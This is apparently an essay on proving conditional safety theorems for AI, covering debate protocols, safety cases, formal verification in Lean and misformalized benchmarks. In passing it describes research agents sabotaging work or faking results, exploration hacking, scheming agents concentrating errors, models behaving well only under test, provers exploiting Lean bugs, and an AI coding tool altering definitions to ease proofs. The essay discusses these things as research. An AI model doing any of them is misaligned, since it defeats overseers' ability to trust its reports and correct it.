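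Optimal play is a very strong premise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the honest debater in the original framework may need an exponential number of steps. Without that much computing power, honest debaters face the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the false one.

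For example, let x be the product of two huge random primes. A dishonest debater says x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so both know that some range contains a factor. But to win, the honest debater has to say which range, and nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments like this had come up on their own in experiments with human debaters.

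The 2024 protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the large program, this means documenting how and why every piece works, which removes most of the benefit of following a single path.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but no longer require anyone to find the flaw. Their game has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob:

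1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice bets that Bob's latest probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking the earlier ones into account. A random draw from his probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and this implies a verdict on the claim. Alice wins or loses the difference between the verdict and the probability she bet against.
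4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the game returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the human's verdict counts most. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that x is prime and divides the possible factors up to its square root into nine ranges. One range contains a factor, and neither player has any idea which. Bob gives a probability of 8/9 to each of her nine subclaims that a range contains no factor. If Alice picks one and bets that his probability is too low, she wins 1/9 with probability 8/9 and loses 8/9 with probability 1/9, so on average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she bets that it is too high. To profit on average, she would have to know something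 about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities do not reflect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do about this well. For any strategy of Alice's, he has a strategy whose probabilities she cannot tell from the truth on average, and it needs only moderately more computation than hers. He must be able to use Alice's abilities, which is reasonable if both are copies of one model. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows that an efficient strategy exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody could carry out the construction because it requires knowing the true answers.

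Bob could spread doubt across an honest Alice's subclaims even when all of them are true, so the theorem needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is within some distance ε of the truth, his implied probability for the conclusion is within ρ × ε of the truth.

Suppose an argument has nine true subclaims. If the conclusion needs all nine, Bob can say that exactly one is false without saying which. Each of his subclaim probabilities is then off by only 1/9, but the conclusion's probability is off by 1, so ρ is 9. If the conclusion needs only a majority, at least five subclaims must fail to overturn it. Nine errors of 1/9 add up to one expected failure, so the probability of five or more failures is at most 1/5, and ρ is 1.8.

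Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. If he misstates the main claim by some amount, he must misstate at least one subclaim by that amount divided by ρ to stay consistent. Alice picks the subclaim he misstates most. After d rounds, at least 1/ρᵈ of the original error remains, and the human judge exposes it. In a five-round debate, that is about 1/19 of the original error when ρ is 1.8, and about 1/59,000 when ρ is 9. Training would need roughly ρᵈ debates to receive a useful signal.

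The theorem can now be put in the general form. Fix a class of questions, a debate with d rounds, and a small ε. The premises are:

- For all but a fraction ε of the questions, Alice is able to answer the question and every subclaim of her argument correctly.
- For all but a fraction ε, her argument is ρ-stable at every step.
- Training has brought the players close to equilibrium. Bob responds almost as well as possible to Alice's strategy, and Alice has almost the best strategy available to someone who expects that. "Almost" means within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the best payoff.

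The conclusion is that Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly. A correct answer is one that human judgement would support if somebody worked through the entire tree.

These premises do fairly well on the three checks. They can all be true at once, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to build stable arguments from enough independent pieces of evidence. They do not restate the conclusion, since the first concerns what Alice can answer and the conclusion concerns what she does answer. They are harder to test, because nobody can check directly whether Alice knows the answers to subclaims that people cannot judge. But if the first two premises fail and Bob is playing well, Alice's average payoff should fall below a known level, which would warn developers.

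The first version of the paper defined stability by limiting errors in Bob's conditional probabilities, each of which depends on how the earlier subclaims turned out, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who have since become coauthors found the mistake and fixed it by instead limiting errors in the overall probability of each subclaim.

It is also hard to confirm that pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose nine pieces each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If all nine rely on the same source, and so are all right or all wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Checking pieces one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each has the same error rate in both cases. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a 14-year-old who asked others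 to check it, calculates that with a correlation of 0.01 between errors, any amount of evidence is worth at most 100 independent pieces, as measured by variance. The arithmetic is standard and correct, and the problem is likely to arise whenever one model supplies all the evidence.

Mathematical proofs are especially unstable arguments because one false step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

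### The premises of a safety case

A safety case sets out developers' reasons and evidence for believing a system will be safe where they plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Its training through debate continues throughout deployment.

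Much of the argument compares debate with an imaginary process that expands every branch of every argument and asks a simulated human judge about each one. This process would take far too much computation to run, but Buhl and colleagues argue that debate gives nearly the same answers, and that those answers are mostly true. Another important premise is that the model does not engage in exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it.

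The table lists the main premises. The labels in the second column follow from the evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose, but they do not appear in the safety case.

| Premise | Kind | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play at equilibrium | Mathematical | A proof |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Measurable | Diminishing returns, and outputs that look reasonable |
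| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Mathematical, open | Results for much simpler games |
| Exploration hacking is the main way training could still fail | Judgement | None; "mostly a hunch" |
| The models are not exploration hacking | Measurable in principle | No reliable method yet |
| Debate nearly reproduces the exhaustive process | Mathematical | A proof |
| Exhaustive argument leads to the truth | Judgement | Theoretical arguments |
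| Human judges make few systematic errors | Measurable where answers are known, otherwise judgement | Trial debates |
| The simulated judge is faithful to the human ones | Measurable | Tests of whether it could deceive |
| Small errors rarely change a conclusion | Mathematical for one argument, measurable for a set of tasks | None yet |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low | Measurable | Checks on how often and how well it runs |
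| The list of threats is complete | Judgement | Advice from experts |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Judgement | Analysis of possible attacks |
| The agent is unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run | Mathematical, given the error rate | A calculation |

The prover-estimator theorem supplies most of the evidence for two of these rows and none for the rows about judgement. Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can support a strong safety argument with present techniques. They offer it as a way to identify missing research.

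Even the calculation in the last row depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, its error rate is at most 0.1%, and sabotage takes 40 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is at most 10. If errors are independent, the chance of 40 or more is below one in a billion. But a scheming agent might concentrate its errors in a few runs, and then the average guarantees only that the chance is at most 10/40, or 25%. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error could be as harmful as possible, so the calculation should not rely on independence.

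### A bound on the probability of harm

A different conditional theorem is about an AI that is uncertain how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider a system that gives each theory in a collection a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. The main premise is that the true theory is in the collection and has a positive prior weight w.

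If a Bayesian reasoner gives the true theory a starting weight of w, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the theory's weight stays above δ × w forever with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because when the true theory generates the observations, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never increases, so its weight rarely becomes very small. With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/100, the weight has at least a 99% chance of always staying above 1/100,000. A guard could therefore examine every theory above that threshold and block any action to which one of them gives more than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of harm. While the true theory stays above the threshold, every action the guard allows has at most that chance of causing harm.

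The premise about the true theory can hold and does not restate the conclusion, but nobody can test it. If the collection contains every theory a computer could simulate, the premise is plausible, but nobody can compute the weights. If the collection is small, the weights are manageable, but the premise is probably false because practical theories simplify the world. Every theory also needs a definition of harm, which raises the normative question again. The guard may also be too cautious to be useful, since any silly theory with enough weight can block a harmless action.

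### Alignment as generalization

The more recent *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing one vague goal, such as that a self-driving car should drive "safely and comfortably", with many specific requirements. Each requirement consists of a way to measure loss, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. A car that learns to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting ordinary journeys better while it gets worse at rare hazards, so hazards would have their own requirement, which good performance elsewhere could not offset. The aim is for the system to have a small probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from the whole population.

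Their simplest theorem is about testing a finished model. The tester draws some requirements at random, tests the model on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the goal is to show that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.05 on at most 1% of requirements. By the theorem's formulas, 600 requirements with 139 examples each are enough to ensure that a model that falls short of this goal passes with probability at most 5%. The theorem holds for any model, however complicated, provided nobody changes the model in response to the test.

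A second theorem covers training. It assumes that a single model could satisfy practically all the requirements with some margin, and that, however the developer weights the requirements, the learning procedure finds a model whose weighted average loss is close to the best possible. An algorithm can then repeatedly train models, putting more weight on requirements that earlier models violated. The system picks one of the resulting models at random each time, and on average the collection satisfies every requirement used in training. With 1,000 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 32,000 rounds of training, which is far from practical for large models.

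The first of these training premises can fail without anyone noticing. Chouldechova shows, for example, that when base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can meet strict requirements of equal PPV, FPR and FNR. The second is a claim about what training achieves, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say they assume and cannot derive. They also leave open when success on the training requirements carries over to new ones. Assuming that it does would come close to assuming alignment, so they test for it instead.

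The largest question the theorem leaves open is which population of requirements to test. If 10,000 requirements concern politeness and one concerns help with a biological weapon, a model can pass the test with high probability and still fail the requirement that matters most. A model that recognises tests could also behave well in them and badly elsewhere, so the examples would no longer represent the situations people care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

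### When the premises do not quite hold

Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving co-founded, hopes to bring alignment practice as close as possible to one in which theorems provide confidence, "even if the hypotheses of the theorems don't strictly hold". Taken literally, a theorem implies nothing about a system that violates its premises. The proof about WPA2's encryption, for example, offered no protection once a counter value repeated. Whether a theorem still provides some confidence depends on how quickly its conclusion weakens as its premises fail.

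The proof about prover-estimator debate shows how much its bound on Alice's errors weakens when its premises fail. Small violations of two premises weaken it only slightly. Each additional 1% of questions that Alice cannot answer, or for which she has no stable argument, adds about one percentage point to the bound. The bound is much more sensitive to the equilibrium premise, because any shortfall in payoff is multiplied by 2ρᵈ⁺¹. For five rounds, this multiplier is about 68 with ρ = 1.8 and more than a million with ρ = 9. If ρ = 1.8 and the last round is worth up to 1, a shortfall of 0.001 adds nearly 7 percentage points to the bound, and a shortfall of 0.015 pushes it above 100%, which makes it worthless.

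Theorems can also guide practice by suggesting designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its prover hardly changed during training, and in a sample debate from a larger model the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou rightly do not regard this as a refutation, since their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. But the result shows that following design recommendations drawn from a theorem does not guarantee that its premises hold.

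Resolution's founders are therefore right that people can use a theorem to decide what to build and measure before its premises hold. But anyone who wants confidence from premises that hold only approximately should prove a version that includes the size of each premise's failure as a variable, so that the conclusion states how much each failure weakens the guarantee.

### Which questions reduce

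A question reduces well to a conditional theorem when people can establish the premises separately, and more easily than the conclusion. For example, whether a model can forge a signed shutdown request reduces to a count of operations, a hardness assumption and a check that the model cannot read the key. The question of whether a finished model meets most of a given population of requirements also reduces well. UK AISI's question about oversight methods that abstain on unsafe questions may too, if someone can prove the bound for every possible set of unsafe questions.

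Other questions can be turned into conditional theorems only by assuming the hard part. One example is whether a model stays honest once it is more capable than its checkers. The obvious theorem assumes that honesty in checked situations carries over to unchecked ones, which is what people wanted to know. Debate does better, because it divides the problem into parts that different researchers can study. But one of those parts is the assumption that the model does not hold back strategies during training, and a model that did so would be much like the dishonest model people feared. The premise that the true theory has positive weight is similar, because it assumes that somebody has already found a good enough description of the world.

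Some questions cannot be rewritten as conditional theorems. Turning the acceptable risk into a variable in "How much risk is acceptable?" leaves nothing to prove, and the same is true of the scoring function in "Which function should score an AI's outputs?". Nor can we rewrite the question of whether the video service manipulates its viewers, in the ordinary sense of the word, because choosing a sufficient condition that covers the case would mean stipulating an answer that English speakers have left open.

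## Writing the formal statement and checking that it says what was meant

A definition can be exact without meaning what its author intended. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced this problem when it tried to formalize the question of whether every surprising behaviour of a neural network has an explanation. Much of ARC's research depends on this question, including its work on mechanistic anomalies. ARC's intuition was that the answer is yes. Some outside researchers agreed and others did not, but the claim was too informal to argue about productively. ARC wrote a formal version in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which also describes the failed drafts, so readers can follow the question from English to a formal conjecture.

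### ARC's drafts

ARC's No-Coincidence Principle builds on one from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who holds that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. But if the digit 3 made up 11% of it, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the reason can be either a proof or a heuristic argument, which makes a claim plausible without proving it.

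ARC replaced neural networks with Boolean circuits, which compute with gates such as AND and NOT. A surprising behaviour became a property that a random circuit would almost never have by chance. An explanation became a string of advice that helps a program recognise something special about the circuit. Each draft has this form:

> There is a fast program V that reads a circuit C and an advice string π. If C has the surprising property, some short π makes V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no π does.

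"Fast" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of C.

In the first circuit draft, C takes n bits and returns one bit, and the surprising property is that it returns 1 for every input. But some of the most natural ways to generate random circuits, such as stacking many layers of random gates, mostly produce circuits that return the same bit for every input, so always returning 1 is not surprising. V must accept every circuit that always returns 1, so the draft is false if more than 1% of random circuits do.

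Suppose instead that random circuits behaved like random functions. V could run C on ten fixed inputs and accept if C returned 1 each time. This V would accept every circuit with the property, and a random circuit with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The draft would be true, but V would never read the advice, so the result would have nothing to do with explanations.

The next draft used circuits that take 2n bits and return n bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because each input to a random function has only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing n zeros. With n = 100, nobody could try enough inputs to expect to find one that does. But random circuits still didn't behave like random functions.

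ARC solved this with reversible circuits, in which every gate is a one-to-one map. The whole circuit then shuffles the possible inputs and cannot give the same output for all of them. Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits with enough layers are practically indistinguishable from random shuffles. Here is the final version in full, with a name added for the property:

> Call a reversible circuit C on 3n bits *zero-avoiding* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the same for all n, that takes C and an advice string π and satisfies two conditions:
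>
> - For every zero-avoiding C, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
> - For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π makes V accept.

ARC suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned bits and applies a random one of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps on three bits.

With n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If C is a random shuffle, each of them has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is

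(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e^(−1024) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For general n, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ). Zero-avoiding circuits do exist. One flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones, and its structure is obvious.

Hilton adds that the property has to be so unlikely that chance would not produce it in any circuit. The property fails this test at n = 10, because ARC's recipe can produce more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different circuits. But as n grows, the probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. At n = 20, the probability is about 10^(−455,000), and there are fewer than 10^(70,000) circuits.

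ARC had also tried the principle on graphs, where the surprising outcome was a random graph with far more triangles than expected. Hilton recounts that the principle was true there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason, because the setting wasn't rich enough. A formal statement that is easy to prove may have lost the interesting part of the question.

### What an answer to ARC's conjecture would show

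One input is enough to prove that a circuit is not zero-avoiding, but there is no obvious short proof that a circuit is zero-avoiding. ARC points out that deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. If V had to reject every circuit that is not zero-avoiding, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "no" answers have short proofs, "yes" answers do too. ARC's researchers and most complexity theorists think that claim is false.

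Requiring V to reject only 99% of random circuits makes the task much easier, because V can accept any circuit with suspicious structure. Suppose C leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so C is zero-avoiding with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V can accept all such circuits, including those that are not zero-avoiding, because they are a tiny share of random circuits.

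ARC's argument for coNP-hardness contains a slip. It turns any circuit C with a one-bit output into a reversible circuit C′ that leaves its last n bits alone when C(x) = 1 and flips them when C(x) = 0. According to a footnote, C′ is zero-avoiding exactly when C is satisfiable, meaning that some x gives 1. The word should be *unsatisfiable*, because any x that gives 1 leaves the final zeros in place. The conclusion still holds, and most readers would supply the right word without noticing, but a proof assistant would have rejected the step.

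ARC's researchers suspect that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit is zero-avoiding purely by chance, which may be impossible even though such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. They still think someone could find a specific V that probably works. A refutation would also be hard to find. If fewer than 1% of random circuits are zero-avoiding, then NP = coNP implies that a suitable V exists, so refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. A theorem prover may therefore fail to settle the conjecture, even though it is stated precisely.

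If someone refuted the conjecture, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. But the conjecture could also be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC thinks it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as another clever sampling method, and would then want to revise it. Even a satisfying proof would leave much unresolved, because trained networks are not reversible circuits, and the existence of a short advice string does not mean that anyone can find it.

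In replies to comments, ARC reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. A later argument shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100% for circuits that are not zero-avoiding, though V may become exponentially slower as the permitted error shrinks. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible but does not see why the extra assumption should hold.

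### How often formal statements are wrong

ARC's researchers worked on a single statement and knew exactly what they wanted from it. Larger collections give some idea how often people and AI systems make mistakes when they formalize ordinary mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of Lean problems that developers use to test theorem provers. Its automatic checkers made 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these sets, which contain about 10,300 problems in total. For 398 of these findings, the computer could certify that something was wrong, for example with a counterexample.

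These totals are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and many of the other findings may be false alarms. Half of the certified findings came from one set, ProverBench, and concerned its use of axioms or `sorry`. The largest set, FormalMath, had 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems. Checkers of this kind miss most errors of meaning, so the true rate could be much higher.

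Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by where they arise. Fidelity faults occur when the Lean statement omits or misrepresents part of the problem. Evaluation loopholes let software accept something that does not prove the statement. Maintenance faults include definitions that change between versions of Mathlib, copies of a problem set that drift apart, and problems that were wrong in the original source.

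Many fidelity faults come from Lean's conventions. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a natural number from a smaller one. One FormalMath problem defines M as the numbers a² + 1 and N as the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which turns 2² − 4 × 2 into 0 instead of −4. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, which is contained in M, so the Lean statement is false.

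Another problem was supposed to assume that N is the smallest period of an infinite word. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so the hypotheses contradicted each other and the statement was vacuously true.

Experts can misjudge these cases too. One of the audit's main examples is a textbook exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", and Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result requires that assumption. But the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees the required subspace in every dimension, so the Lean statement is more general than the exercise and still true.

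Errors in formal statements can make a theorem prover look worse or better than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. The original version of ProofNet contained statements that were too weak, and success rates fell when they tested provers on a corrected version.

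Language models can help check formal statements, but the ones in the audit raised too many false alarms. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2, since superseded, detected 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was better at detecting missing conditions than at detecting formulas that differed in meaning from the English.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a statement listed as Erdős problem 124. The problem asks when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of some given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. It requires the sum of 1/(d − 1) over the bases d to be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

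Erdős had posed two versions. The easier one allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, and Brown's criterion then settles it quickly. If the permitted powers are listed in increasing order and each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries in the list. For each base d, the powers of d listed before an entry a add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums total at least a − 1, as required. If the number 1 is not allowed, the criterion fails at the first step.

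Aristotle proved the easier version. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and nobody had noticed the consequence until Aristotle found the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as an undetected misformalization. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, gives a more careful account in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. He says the proof does settle a problem that Erdős posed in two rather obscure collections from 1997, and that the harder version is in a 1996 paper with three coauthors. Bloom thinks Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but he calls this speculation.

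Bloom's account is more convincing because he compared the original sources. If he is right, even a perfect translation into Lean would not have prevented the confusion. People worked out within hours what had happened, because the proof was suspiciously short and Bloom knew the history of the problem.

### Formal Conjectures

Aristotle's target came from a public collection that Google DeepMind released in 2025. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that it now contains 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations:

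| What went wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean read the notation differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| Lean's types or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified |
| The translator got the logic or a hypothesis wrong | 140 | A missing condition made the statement false |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | "For large enough N" was only implied |
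| Somebody had misreported the problem | 15 | "Equal to" replaced "at most" |
| The original mathematics was wrong | 1 | A missing upper bound made the problem trivial |

The first three rows, 87% of the total, cover mistakes in translation. The other mistakes came from the informal text, and some of them led Bloom to clarify the problems on his website.

A person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution. The collection also includes 2,144 test statements, most with proofs, that check whether definitions behave as expected. DeepMind's AlphaProof and other systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When a system succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find a misformalization.

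A later audit of 100 statements, drawn at random from those that are not open conjectures, still found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. This is probably the best available estimate of how often careful people get a formal statement wrong, though the rate may be different for open conjectures.

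### Why alignment statements are riskier

Adamczewski chose conjectures about integer sequences for his benchmark partly because they are relatively unlikely to be misformalized. Most use only whole numbers and elementary operations, with no long chain of definitions. A sequence also comes with a list of known terms, so a computer can check whether the formal definition produces those terms.

A formal definition of "manipulates" or "accepts correction" can't be checked against a list of known terms, only against a few cases that nearly everyone agrees on. A definition may also do well on Carnap's tests for replacing an inexact concept and still contain a coding error. Such an error is harder to notice when nobody is sure what the right definition is. In the Formal Conjectures collection, only 13% of the known errors began in the informal text. The share is likely to be higher in alignment,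 where the informal text is usually the least settled part.

Mathematicians also have a sense of how hard a problem should be, so they are suspicious of a ten-line proof of a famous conjecture. Alignment researchers have little experience to judge difficulty by. If an AI proved in ten lines that some training method prevents deception, they might not know whether to trust the result or look for a missing hypothesis.

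### A working procedure

A 2026 grant proposal on the website Manifund outlines a good way to handle these risks. A mathematician asks for between $7,000 and $30,000 to formalize existing alignment mathematics in Lean. For each result, the mathematician would write a short article containing only the definitions and statements, a note of any differences from the source, and a Lean file with the same content. AI systems would supply most of the proofs in separate files.

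People should write the formal statement because an AI that has to prove it may have a reason to change it. The mathematician has seen Claude Code occasionally alter definitions to make a proof easier. Writing the statement by hand is practical when it is much shorter than the proof. It also helps to finish the statement before anyone has a proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean users could check a 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, against a statement already in Formal Conjectures.

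The next step is to prove small test lemmas. Here are Lean definitions for ARC's property, followed by two tests:

```
def EndsInZeros (n : ℕ) (x : Fin (3 * n) → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : Fin (3 * n), 2 * n ≤ i.val → x i = false

def ZeroAvoiding (n : ℕ)
    (C : (Fin (3 * n) → Bool) → (Fin (3 * n) → Bool)) : Prop :=
  ∀ x, EndsInZeros n x → ¬ EndsInZeros n (C x)

theorem flip_avoids (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) :
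    ZeroAvoiding n (fun x i => !(x i)) := by
  intro x hx hy
  have h₁ := hx ⟨2 * n, by omega⟩ (le_refl _)
  have h₂ := hy ⟨2 * n, by omega⟩ (le_refl _)
  simp [h₁] at h₂

theorem unchanged_does_not (n : ℕ) :
    ¬ ZeroAvoiding n (fun x => x) := by
  intro h
  exact h (fun _ => false) (fun _ _ => rfl) (fun _ _ => rfl)
```

The tests show that a circuit that flips every bit is zero-avoiding and that one that changes nothing is not. The flipping test needs the hypothesis `hn` because, when n is 0, the circuit has no bits, the empty string counts as ending in 0 zeros, and no circuit is zero-avoiding. The n = 0 case doesn't matter in a conjecture about large n, but the same oversight about 0 made the hypotheses about the infinite word contradictory.

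The next step is to try to prove the negation of the whole statement, and to look for a trivial proof of the statement itself. For a claim that some V exists, this search should start with the simplest candidates. ARC's second condition correctly rules out a V that accepts everything, and the first rules out one that rejects everything. The sampling V exposed a flaw in an earlier draft. Reordering the quantifiers is another useful check. If the conjecture allowed a different V for each n and each circuit size, V could contain a table of all the zero-avoiding circuits of that size. The statement would then be trivially true, as long as those circuits made up less than 1% of the total. Running many such attempts with an AI prover takes little effort, and people should read every success.

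Lean can treat a mistyped name as a new variable without warning, and the line `set_option autoImplicit false` turns this off. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend declaring open statements with `proof_wanted` instead of ending them with `sorry`, because other code can cite a statement that ends in `sorry` as if someone had proved it.

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a finished proof uses, so a hidden `sorry` will show up. So will `native_decide`, a shortcut that trusts the result of compiled code and relies on an axiom outside the standard three. Compiler bugs have let people prove false statements this way.

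The last step is to compare the proof with the target file. The Manifund proposal uses Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers that checks whether a proof establishes the target statement and uses only permitted axioms. Adamczewski used a similar tool, SafeVerify, which also rejects a proof if its author has changed any definitions. When he rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's 147 successes with Comparator, the total fell to 144. Comparator rejected proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted proofs of two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Running both tools takes little work compared with finding the proof.

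An independent check matters because provers trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit bugs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could make Lean report success on a theorem that its kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. SafeVerify requires every target theorem to be present and rechecks each one in a fresh kernel.

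None of these tools can compare the target file with the idea in its author's head. The mathematician behind the Manifund proposal wants to test how well people spot deliberately misleading formal statements, which nobody seems to know yet. The mathematician also acknowledges that theoretical alignment research currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system exists. The proposal therefore starts with work that already has definitions, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from their better options instead of always taking the best one, and logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

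## Testing the premises and reporting what was shown

A conditional theorem can have a valid proof and a statement that means what its author intended, but still imply nothing about a real system because one of its premises is false of that system. The premises of a theorem about a chatbot's filter may only have to describe a piece of code, while those of a theorem about an AI that balances a power grid also have to describe the grid, the weather and the customers.

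### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would have developers write that description down as part of the system. Their approach has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The simplest guarantee is a conditional theorem:

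> If world model W is accurate, the AI violates specification S with probability at most c.

The verifier needs the world model W because most harm happens outside the computer. Without W, it could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain sentence, but not that the chatbot's advice hurts nobody, because that depends on what people do with the advice.

The main argument for all this work is that testing cannot justify high confidence. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but the world model for a bridge is small, mostly loads, materials and wind.

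Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level has no model, and the assumptions stay hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models audited by human experts and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

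People are especially hard to model. One suggestion is to list everything a person might do and require the AI to meet the specification in every case. The list works like an adversary class and involves a similar tradeoff, since it may omit something a person actually does, but adding more actions may make the requirement too strict for any useful AI to meet.

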